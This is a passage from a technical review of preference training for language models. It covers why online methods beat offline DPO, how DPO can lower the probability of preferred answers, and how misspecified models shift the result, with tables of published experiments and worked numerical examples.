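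PPO also needed considerable tuning. Its basic version solved 18.0% of introductory APPS problems, less than half the supervised model's rate. PPO's rate rose to 44.4% with larger batches, a reference model that slowly followed the policy, and normalised estimates of how much better each answer was than expected. The comparison is therefore between a carefully tuned PPO and less carefully tuned versions of DPO.

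A safety task gives clearer evidence about mismatched data. Xu and colleagues started with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on a general instruction dataset, and used separate preference data on helpfulness and safety. The starting model gave safe answers 42% of the time. DPO raised this to 55%, and fine-tuning the model on safe answers from the preference data before DPO raised it to 72%. Removing pairs with two unsafe answers raised the rate to 81%. Also removing pairs with two safe answers raised it to 96% but made the model less helpful.

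Training on new samples largely solved DPO's safety problem. Iterative DPO's safety rate reached 87% after one round and 99.7% after two, slightly above PPO's 99.5%. However, its answers were much less helpful. On a scale where a published model scores zero, iterative DPO scored −2.96 for helpfulness after four rounds and PPO scored +1.69.

### Why online training does better

Comparisons of PPO with DPO vary both the algorithm and the data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the data in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training.

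The researchers trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model and used it to relabel four public datasets. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy trained directly on these labels. In the online runs, a preference model of the same size learned from the same labels, then judged pairs of answers sampled from the policy during training. Online training therefore received no extra judgements from the golden model. Finally, the golden model compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed opponent, which had trained online with direct access to the golden model.

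Win rates again rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, for both online and offline policies. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often, and their best win rates were higher on all four datasets. The advantage was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena conversations. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain why the offline policies did worse.

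They tested five possible explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online pairs cover more answers | Train offline on the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Offline answers are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by the final online policy | Only a slight improvement over the supervised model |
| Offline policies are worse at classifying pairs | Compare classification accuracy with win rate | Separate preference models classify better, but accuracy doesn't predict win rate |
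| Losses that compare two answers suit offline data badly | Use a loss closer to supervised fine-tuning | The gap persists |
| The policy is too small | Train larger policies | The gap persists |

To test whether coverage explains the advantage of online training, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run. Training on those pairs in their original order reproduces the run, apart from small numerical differences. When they shuffled the pairs, the data still covered the same answers, but most of the advantage disappeared. A little shuffling did no harm, so the pairs don't have to come from the exact current policy.

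This result limits what the theory of Song and colleagues can explain. Their upper bound guarantees a good policy if the pairs cover its answers and the learned rewards are accurate on those pairs. The shuffled data had the coverage but didn't produce the expected policy. The lowest possible loss on a fixed dataset doesn't depend on the order of the pairs, so the difference probably comes from the path training takes before it stops.

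High-quality answers were not enough either. The final online policies had very high win rates, and the golden model labelled the pairs they generated, but a new policy trained offline on these pairs still had a far lower win rate than the policy that wrote them. Tang and colleagues suspect that the usual theory fails here because it assumes the data include every possible answer. A dataset of excellent answers contains few of the mediocre ones that a supervised model writes at the start of training, so it offers little direct evidence about which of those to avoid.

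The classification test matches the earlier finding that ranking accuracy and win rate can diverge. Offline policies learned to classify 60% to 70% of the original pairs correctly, while online policies stayed slightly below 50% but wrote better answers. The online policies kept changing the distribution of their training pairs, so they never trained for long on any fixed set.

None of the five explanations accounts for the gap by itself. The best supported is that training works better on pairs that resemble what the policy currently writes. In a final set of experiments, offline training improved when the pairs were generated to be close to the starting policy's output, which in effect copies the first stage of an online run. The models were small by current standards, and Tang and colleagues used IPO in their main experiments, so the size of the gap may differ for DPO on newer models.

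### Adding fresh samples to DPO

Online DPO applies the same idea to the DPO loss. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, a human or model judge chooses one, and the policy trains on that pair before writing more. Tang and colleagues credit this kind of online training to Guo and colleagues, among others. Iterative DPO is a cheaper compromise that collects a large batch of pairs between training rounds. Both methods need new labels, which Huang and colleagues consider costly and often impractical to collect.

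Song and colleagues' Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO) trains on fixed pairs with the DPO loss, but also samples answers from the current policy, without labelling them, to estimate and penalise its KL divergence. On Reddit summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge, HyPO raised the win rate and lowered the KL divergence. Yuan and colleagues use the same abbreviation for an unrelated method.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL from reference model |
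|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO with online KL penalty | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO with online KL penalty | 50.5% | 49.0 |

These averages over three training runs show that part of DPO's deficit comes from failing to control what the policy writes, since the added samples contained no new information about preferences. PPO still had higher win rates in comparable experiments, so the KL penalty does not provide all the benefits of online reinforcement learning.

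The gain was smaller for a chat model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 25.3% before preference training to 30.9% with DPO and 32.2% with the hybrid method, which adds the online KL penalty. In this experiment, Song and colleagues also penalised long answers in the hybrid method but not in DPO, so the difference isn't due to the KL penalty alone. The hybrid method took 18 hours to train, compared with 3 for DPO, which removes much of DPO's advantage in training time.

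In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026) compared DPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) on a task whose answers must follow a strict format. They trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker. The rewards came from about 90,000 records of listeners accepting or rejecting settings. GRPO is an online reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Here, it gave malformed answers the lowest possible reward.

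| β | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

The table gives the share of answers in the correct format on requests about vocal clarity that the models had not seen in training. GRPO was far more reliable because it could penalise a new formatting mistake as soon as the policy made it, whereas a fixed dataset contains only the mistakes its original generator made.

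Each increase in β helped the smaller DPO model, but the larger model's success rate rose to 69% and then fell to 10%. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty can prevent a model from learning the format. They also report that DPO failed completely at β = 0, but the DPO loss as they define it can't have caused this, because at β = 0 the loss is log 2 for every policy and its gradient is zero. It is also unclear how many of the failures DPO caused, because the untrained models were given a longer prompt than the trained ones.

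They then applied DPO to models already trained with GRPO, using pairs drawn largely from those models' own answers. The best result came from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, whose score rose from 0.52 to 0.60, where 1 is the best setting for each request. All its answers kept the correct format, and four repeat runs averaged 0.58. However, the extra DPO stage improved the score in only four of the ten configurations, and in one the score fell from 0.50 to 0.27. Starting from a good online policy and using its own samples made DPO useful here, but not reliably.

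### When a fixed set of pairs is enough

Preference pairs can rarely cover every kind of answer a language model might write. DPO can still work because the model uses the same parameters for all answers, so training on one comparison also changes the probabilities of similar answers. Coverage then depends on whether the pairs include enough different features, such as tone, accuracy or level of detail.

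Song and colleagues illustrate this with three answers described by two features. The first answer has only feature A, the second has half of each feature, and the third has only feature B. The rewards printed in the paper make the third answer the worst, which contradicts the paper's conclusion. Swapping the weights of the two features fixes the example and gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10. Suppose the reference model gives all three answers equal probability, β = 10, and the training pairs compare only the first two.

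| Answer | Reward | In the data? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only feature A | 1 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Half of each | 5.5 | Yes | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Only feature B | 10 | No | 0.33 | 0.49 |

The policy learns from the labels that replacing half of feature A with feature B adds 4.5 to the reward. Making the same change to the second answer produces the third, so the policy correctly makes the third answer the most likely. Both answers in the data become less likely, which is harmless in this case.

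In a larger simulation, Song and colleagues created 100 answers with 16 features and labelled pairs from only the first 50. DPO correctly raised the probability of the best answer, which was not among those 50. They then gave each of 500 answers its own independent probability and labelled pairs from half of them. This time, DPO raised the average probability of the unlabelled half regardless of how good those answers were. Real language models lie somewhere between these cases, and nobody can easily check in advance which features a dataset covers.

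Fixed pairs can also be enough for a particular purpose. In their safety experiment, Xu and colleagues got 96% safe answers with filtered data and a better-matched reference model. On Chatbot Arena data, Tang and colleagues used shuffled pairs to bring offline training close to the online result. Olmo 3 also improved with fixed pairs, and PPO's average lead over DPO was small in the comparison by Ivison and colleagues.

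These results don't contradict the large gaps in programming. A chat model can often improve by picking up a general habit that appears throughout the data, such as giving more detail or refusing unsafe requests. But a program can fail because of one wrong token, and the policy may make errors that no pair contains. Before starting online training, a developer can sample answers from the starting model and check whether the pairs include its typical mistakes. If they don't, one round of new pairs from that model is a smaller first test than a full online run.

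## Why can DPO make the preferred answer less likely?

The DPO loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely, because the loss depends only on the difference between their log ratios. Suppose the reference model gives both answers a probability of 10%, and training lowers the chosen answer to 5% and the rejected one to 1%. The log ratios become log(5/10) = −0.69 and log(1/10) = −2.30, so their difference rises from 0 to 1.61. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62. The loss would be the same if training had instead raised the chosen answer to 15% and lowered the rejected one to 3%.

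The 14 percentage points that the two answers lost must have gone to other answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the training loss also falls. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

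Some displacement can occur even when DPO works perfectly. *MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument by Rafailov and colleagues that DPO inevitably makes the chosen answers less likely. If the chosen answers follow the reference model's own distribution, then

average over chosen answers of log (π / π_ref) = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The right side is never positive, so any movement away from the reference model lowers the average. "Inevitably" is too strong when the two distributions differ, but the average also falls in the three-answer example. If the starting model writes all the pairs, the optimal policy for β = 1 raises the win rate from 50% to 69% but lowers the average log-probability of the chosen answers by 0.26, because it makes b less likely and b is the chosen answer in half of the pairs.

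### The gradient-field argument

Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, compare how strongly the loss pushes on each answer. Let u be the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the reference model, and let v be the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss on the pair is log(1 + (v/u)^β), and its slopes are

slope in u = −β v^β / [u (u^β + v^β)]

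slope in v = β v^β / [v (u^β + v^β)]

Here u is the chosen answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model, and v is the same ratio for the rejected answer. The DPO loss's slope in u is v/u times its slope in v, with the opposite sign. When training starts, u and v are both 1, so the two slopes are equally steep. Once v is a fifth of u, the loss is five times as steep in v, so the rejected answer's probability falls faster than the chosen one's rises.

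This argument assumes that training can change the two probabilities separately. Under that assumption, the loss always decreases as the chosen answer's probability increases, so every training step raises that probability. The argument can therefore explain why the probability rises slowly, but not why it falls. The imbalance also disappears when measured in log-probabilities, because the two slopes then have the same size. The key to the fall is that the pushes on the two answers partly cancel when the answers are similar, as Feng and colleagues suggest informally, without running experiments.

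### How one update can lower both answers

A network uses the same parameters for both answers, so pushing one down can drag the other down with it. Let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities. A small DPO step moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, which has these approximate effects:

change in log π(chosen) ∝ ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

change in log π(rejected) ∝ g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²

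The dot product g_c · g_r is large when raising one answer's probability also raises the other's. If it exceeds ‖g_c‖², the chosen answer becomes less likely. For example, if g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (2, 1), the dot product is 2 and ‖g_c‖² is 1. The chosen answer's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the rejected answer's falls by 3, so the gap between them widens by 2.

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence gradient entanglement, and *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) includes a theorem that the rejected answer also becomes less likely whenever the chosen one meets this condition. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured the dot product for a supervised Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback test pairs and found that it was positive for 71.4% of them. A positive product makes the chosen answer less likely unless the upward push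 outweighs it. Some UltraFeedback pairs are nearly identical, such as two sentences about Dan getting a coke that differ by a few words.

Razin and colleagues produced displacement with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They first used supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then trained the model with DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

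| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of Yes |

Researchers had previously attributed displacement to conflicts between training examples, to long answers or to the supervised stage. Displacement can happen without any of these. It occurred in an experiment that used one example with one-token answers, and models that skipped the supervised stage gave similar results.

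A model turns the prompt into a vector called the hidden embedding, and scores each token by taking the dot product of this embedding with the token's own stored vector. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". This raises the score of any token whose vector has a positive dot product with that difference.

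The example below uses invented vectors. The first number represents negation, and Never is more negative than No. The difference between No and Never is (−0.5, −1), and training moves the hidden embedding by twice that difference.

| Token | Vector | Change in score | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 0) | −1 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| Never | (1.5, 1) | −3.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
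| Yes | (−1, 0) | +1 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

Training made No much more likely relative to Never, in line with the preference label. But it also moved the model away from negation, which made both answers less likely, and most of the lost probability went to Yes.

### Where the probability goes in longer answers

In longer answers, the lost probability can also move to whatever output is already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. Lowering one token's probability through a softmax raises each other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training lowers the last one. A gradient step of size 1 changes them to 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The most likely token gains 10 percentage points but the rejected token loses less than 1, so most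 of the gain comes from the two tokens in between.

If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the upward push on the chosen token cancels this effect on the other scores. Once the two answers diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the cancellation is incomplete.

*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports this pattern in programming. Its experiments tracked the average log-probabilities of several types of answer to 500 prompts. All of them fell during DPO, the rejected answers and close variants most, while probability moved to the model's most likely output. Whether this is harmful depends on how good that output is. In the three-answer example, the starting model's most likely answer is b, so moving all the probability to b would leave the win rate at 50%.

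Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) caution in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* against using the squeezing effect to explain a whole DPO run. The effect describes a single downward push on an answer's probability, but DPO also pushes up the probability of chosen answers, and the interaction between the two changes during training.

### Finding and removing harmful pairs

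Razin and colleagues derived a score for identifying the pairs that cause displacement, called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). Let H be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of an answer. Then

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − ‖H(chosen)‖²

The score has the same form as the condition under which the chosen answer's probability falls, but with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. It is an approximation because the derivation treats the embeddings as directly adjustable and replaces some varying coefficients with 1.

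To test it, they trained three models on 512-pair subsets with different CHES scores. On UltraFeedback, subsets with higher scores always lowered the chosen answers' log-probabilities more, while those with low scores raised them. Edit distance did not predict displacement in this test, although Pal and colleagues had suggested that the problem comes from pairs whose answers differ by only a few edits.

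The most serious example involved safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests and had each write two answers to every prompt in a safety benchmark. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not, and refusals counted as better. For more than 70% of prompts, both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose between them.

Training on these pairs with DPO cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma 2B and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 8B. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. The models had written the pairs themselves, so answers from outside the model can't explain the failure. As in the No and Never example, training the models to prefer one refusal to another moved probability towards compliance.

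Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised fine-tuning loss on the chosen answers also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked similarly, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept. Pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. This agrees with the safety experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which removing pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers made the model safer.

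Discarding at least 85% of the data is a serious drawback in general chat training, where the pairs may contain other useful information. Razin and colleagues themselves think displacement is often harmless in that setting and doesn't need fixing.

### Penalising a fall in the chosen answer

Pal and colleagues proposed a different remedy, DPO-Positive, in *Smaug* (2024). It adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The quantity inside the loss becomes

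β × [log ratio of chosen − log ratio of rejected − λ × max(0, −log ratio of chosen)]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the chosen answer is at or above its original probability. In the opening example, the bracket equals 1.61 − 0.69λ. If λ is above 2.3, this is negative, so lowering the chosen answer's probability to 5% and the rejected answer's to 1% raises the loss.

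*Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues that DPO-Positive has the same flaw as DPO, because a policy can still reach a very low loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability close to zero. The policy avoids the penalty by keeping the chosen answer at its original probability, but the probability taken from the rejected answer can still go to any other answer.

Yang and colleagues' DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's log ratio by a number slightly below 1. This weakens training against the rejected answer and makes the chosen answer more likely than under DPO, but usually narrows the gap between the two answers. Yang and colleagues report better win rates than DPO for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B. It isn't clear that preventing displacement produced the improvement, because the weaker training against rejected answers could also explain it.

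### Does displacement lower the win rate?

A policy almost never generates the exact text of a long chosen answer, so lowering that answer's probability has almost no direct effect on the win rate. The win rate falls only if the policy generates worse answers more often.

A moderate fall in the preferred answer's likelihood can accompany better results. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, then used a reward model to estimate the probability of beating GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models on 433 prompts. The best results usually came when the preferred answers had a middling likelihood. A slightly lower likelihood went with more varied output and higher win probabilities, while a higher likelihood went with better recall of facts.

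They also identified two warning signs that the fall in likelihood has gone too far. One is a drop in entropy across the ten most likely next tokens, which means the model spreads probability less evenly among them. In DPO and IPO runs, this entropy often began to fall at about the same time as the win probability. The other sign, seen mainly with the hinge loss, is a drop in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random. These are correlations, so they don't show that changing the likelihood alone would change the win rate.

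Making rejected answers less likely contributes to displacement, but it can also be useful. When Wang and colleagues removed this pressure early in DPO training, the win rate fell. They also tested a schedule that gives more weight to chosen answers early and to rejected answers later, and it beat standard DPO on AlpacaEval for every model they tried. These results suggest that some early pressure against rejected answers helps, but DPO may apply too much.

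Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of displacement and falling win rates together in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective that penalises changes in probability only for answers in the dataset. This objective does not penalise moving probability to answers outside the dataset. If at least one of those answers has a reward as high as those in the dataset, the best policy for this objective cuts the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its original value.

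A loss called SquaredPO is designed to remove this incentive. It replaces β with β divided by the answer's probability ratio, so halving an answer's probability doubles its β. Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained to summarise Reddit posts, and win rates were measured against the original model. The second column gives the corresponding limit for each loss, including χPO, which uses a chi-squared penalty.

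| Loss | Limit on answers in the dataset | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs | After 4 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 37% | 51.8% | 45.0% | 34.7% |
| χPO | 57% | 51.2% | 48.9% | 48.3% |
| SquaredPO | 100% | 50.8% | 50.6% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first epoch kept losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. However, preventing this decline brought little gain in win rate. DPO's win rate peaked after one epoch, when many chosen answers had already become less likely, and SquaredPO's was similar at that point (24.8% for DPO and 24.5% for SquaredPO on AlpacaEval 2). The experiment also used β = 0.01, which lets a policy move very far from the reference model over four epochs. SquaredPO strengthens the pull towards the reference model as answers lose probability, so it may be stable because it limits movement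 in general.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) describes a version of DPO with a supervised loss that largely stopped the chosen answers from losing probability, but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target. The paper also cites a comparison by Li (2026) in which none of 20 DPO variants beat standard DPO after correction for multiple tests.

Displacement often accompanies poor win rates, but it causes them only when the lost probability goes to worse answers. The refusal experiment is a clear case of this, because removing the pairs most responsible for displacement reversed the damage. In ordinary chat training, a fall in the chosen answers' probability is weak evidence of a problem until someone samples the policy to see what it now writes instead.

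## What happens when the model cannot represent the true reward?

DPO can make the best answer less likely even at the exact minimum of its loss. Gopalan and colleagues show how this happens when a model has too few parameters to represent the true reward. The outcome then depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data, and DPO and RLHF can produce different policies.

### The closest reward the model can express

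A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so the implicit rewards it can represent usually do not include the true reward. Statisticians call such a model misspecified.

Suppose a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability p, and the policy implies a probability q. Training can't reduce the part of the loss that comes from noisy labels, so with unlimited data, minimising the DPO loss means minimising

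sum over pairs of n(y₁, y₂) × KL(p ‖ q)

where n(y₁, y₂) is the number of times the data compare the two answers. Gopalan and colleagues describe this as projecting the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express. When the true reward is outside that set, a better fit on one pair can mean a worse fit on another, and the counts decide which pair wins.

### An example with one parameter

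Their example has one prompt and three answers, which I will call good (true reward 2), fair (1) and bad (0).

 Under Bradley-Terry, the judge prefers good to fair 73% of the time, fair to bad 73% of the time, and good to bad 88% of the time. The policy has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

fair: e^θ, good: e^(−θ), bad: 1

The starting model has θ = 0 and gives each answer a probability of one third. Raising θ makes fair more likely relative to bad, but it makes good less likely by the same factor. Fitting each comparison therefore requires a different θ.

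| Comparison | True reward gap | Gap the policy implies | θ that matches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair minus bad | 1 | βθ | 1/β |
| Fair minus good | −1 | 2βθ | −1/(2β) |
| Good minus bad | 2 | −βθ | −2/β |

The table below shows the DPO solution for each mix of comparisons in the data, with β = 2. The last row gives the RLHF solution for the true reward.

| Data | θ | Fair | Good | Bad | Average reward | Win rate against the start |
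|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 50.0% |
| Almost all fair against bad | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 47.5% |
| Almost all fair against good | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 51.9% |
| Almost all good against bad | −1.00 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 1.42 | 58.6% |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.21 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 51.6% |
| RLHF with the true reward | −0.33 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 1.13 | 52.6% |

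When comparisons of fair and bad answers dominate, DPO cuts the probability of the best answer from 0.33 to 0.19, and both the average reward and the win rate fall. Changing β affects how far they fall but doesn't prevent it. DPO moves θ in the wrong direction once these comparisons make up more than about 62% to 67% of the data, depending on what the rest contain.

This example has unlimited labels that follow Bradley-Terry exactly, and training reaches the true minimum of the loss. Coverage is also good, because no policy can make an answer more than three times as likely as the starting model does. The global coverage that Song and colleagues require is therefore not enough when the model can't express the reward.

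RLHF can't lower the average reward here if its reward model is accurate. The starting model is one of the available policies and has a KL penalty of zero, so the policy with the highest penalised reward must have an average reward at least as high as the starting model's. DPO has no such guarantee, and it can also move the policy too far from the starting model. Training on comparisons of good and bad produces the highest win rate in the table, but the resulting policy scores 0.89 on the KL-regularised objective, compared with 1.00 for the starting model.

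The harmful case depends on a mismatch between the pairs and the starting model. If the starting model had generated both answers in each pair, the three comparisons would be equally common and DPO would raise the win rate. More generally, training on pairs generated by the starting model raises the win rate when β is large enough to keep the policy close to that model, however few parameters it has. The earlier gradient calculation showed that the first small DPO step on such pairs raises the win rate, and because the loss is nearly convex in that region, a small move to its minimum does too. This result does not apply to public datasets whose answers come from many other models.

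### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number δ(y) to the implicit reward of each answer. These numbers absorb the part of the true reward that the policy can't express. Without a constraint they could fit all the labels by themselves and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO restricts them to values that would not change the RLHF solution. For large β, this means

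sum over answers y of π_ref(y) × δ(y) × ∇log π_ref(y) = 0

In the example, the condition reduces to δ(fair) = δ(good). These two values cancel when the loss compares fair with good, so the policy alone has to match the gap between fair and good, which gives θ = −1/(2β), or −0.25 for β = 2. Setting δ(fair) and δ(good) 1.5 above δ(bad) then corrects the other two gaps. AuxDPO reaches this solution for any mix that contains at least two of the three comparisons. RLHF's exact solution is θ = −0.33, and the difference between the two solutions shrinks as β grows.

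For a dataset of n pairs, AuxDPO trains 2n extra numbers and replaces the strict condition with a penalty for violating it. The theory assumes more possible answers than parameters, but a fine-tuning dataset usually contains far fewer answers than the network has parameters. If the gradients of those answers are linearly independent, only δ = 0 meets the condition exactly, which would reduce AuxDPO to ordinary DPO. Its effect in practice therefore depends on how loosely the penalty enforces the condition.

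The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B. One set of tests measured whether the model scored the chosen answer above the rejected one. The answer pairs came from RewardBench 2, a preference dataset, or were built from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. AuxDPO improved on DPO in all 12 comparisons. With Qwen3 trained on UltraFeedback and tested on RewardBench 2, DPO lowered accuracy by 8% relative to the starting model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%. IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one test of Llama 3.2 1B.

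Another test measured the share of MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPO-Positive | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

The overall figures are answer accuracies, although a caption in the paper calls them win rates. No judge compared the models' answers with an opponent's, so the results don't show whether AuxDPO raises win rates. They also don't establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower scores, because AuxDPO's extra numbers could help in other ways, such as by absorbing mistaken labels that the policy would otherwise have to fit.

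### When DPO beats RLHF and when it loses

Both the policy and RLHF's reward model can be limited. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) work out whether DPO or RLHF does better in each case. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and score policies by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward.

| What the models can represent | Better method |
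|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the optimal policy | Tie |
| The true reward, but not the optimal policy | RLHF, or a tie |
| The optimal policy, but not the true reward | DPO, or a tie |
| Neither, and both models can express the same set of rewards | Tie between RLHF and ordinary DPO |
| Neither, and one model can express more rewards than the other | Either |

If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy is limited, RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy available. DPO instead finds the policy whose implied preferences best fit the data, which may not be the best policy. If the reward model is limited but the policy is not, DPO can express the true preferences directly, while RLHF optimises the policy for the wrong reward.

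When neither model is adequate, Shi and colleagues reduce the comparison between RLHF and DPO to the quality of the rewards they learn. RLHF produces the best available policy for its reward model, and DPO's policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. If both methods select from the same set of rewards using the same data, they learn the same reward and reach the same policy. A larger set doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the reward that best fits the comparisons may still lead to a worse one.

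Fresh samples help in some of these cases. Online DPO changes how often each comparison appears, which can move the projection to a better point. Shi and colleagues construct a case where the reward model and the policy are both inadequate, and online DPO beats both RLHF and ordinary DPO. But sampling doesn't enlarge the set of policies the model can represent. In another of their constructions, the reward model is adequate but the policy is not, and online DPO remains worse than RLHF even with a sampling scheme designed to make its loss follow the KL-regularised objective.

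Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, had earlier reached a result that favours DPO when the reward model is inadequate. They study rewards that are weighted sums of features, and policies whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features plus a normalising constant. If the best available reward differs from the true one by at most ε, their bound for RLHF contains an extra error of 2ε that more data can't remove. The extra error in their bound for DPO is at most proportional to

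β × KL(best available policy ‖ optimal policy)

This shrinks with more data if the user lowers β in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. However, the analysis also assumes that the available policies include the optimal one, in which case the KL divergence is already zero. DPO's advantage therefore comes from giving the policy features that the reward model lacks. This matches the third row of the table, so the two papers agree on this case, although Nika and colleagues use a different score, average reward without subtracting the KL penalty.

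In their results for adequate models, ignoring constants and the loss from the KL penalty, the error is about √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, where n is the amount of data and d_R and d_P are the numbers of reward and policy features. With 100 features for each and β = 0.1, the errors are about 10/√n for RLHF and 1,000/n for DPO.

| Preference pairs | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
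| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

RLHF does better with little data and DPO with plenty. When the reward and the policy both have d features, the crossover comes at d/β² preference pairs. A fixed β leaves an error from the KL penalty that more data can't remove. RLHF can avoid this error by setting β to zero, but DPO's error grows without limit as β approaches zero. Choosing β to balance the two errors gives DPO a total error of about √(d_P/n), where d_P is the number of policy features and n is the number of preference pairs, so RLHF has the advantage whenever the reward needs fewer features than the policy.

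### Why a policy can be harder to learn than a reward

There is a reason to expect the policy to need more. A reward model scores a finished answer, but a language model has to choose each token before it knows how the answer will end. The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each token by exp(q/β), up to normalisation, where

q = β log [average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations after that token]

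Suppose β = 1 and each answer has two tokens. After the first token A, the reference model is equally likely to finish with a reward of 2 or 0. After B, the reward is always 1. The average reward is 1 either way, but q is log((e² + 1)/2) = 1.43 for A and 1 for B. If the reference model reached the reward of 2 after A only 10% of the time, q for A would drop to 0.49, and the optimal policy would favour B more than the reference model does. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a reward model would not need to change, but the policy would need different token probabilities.

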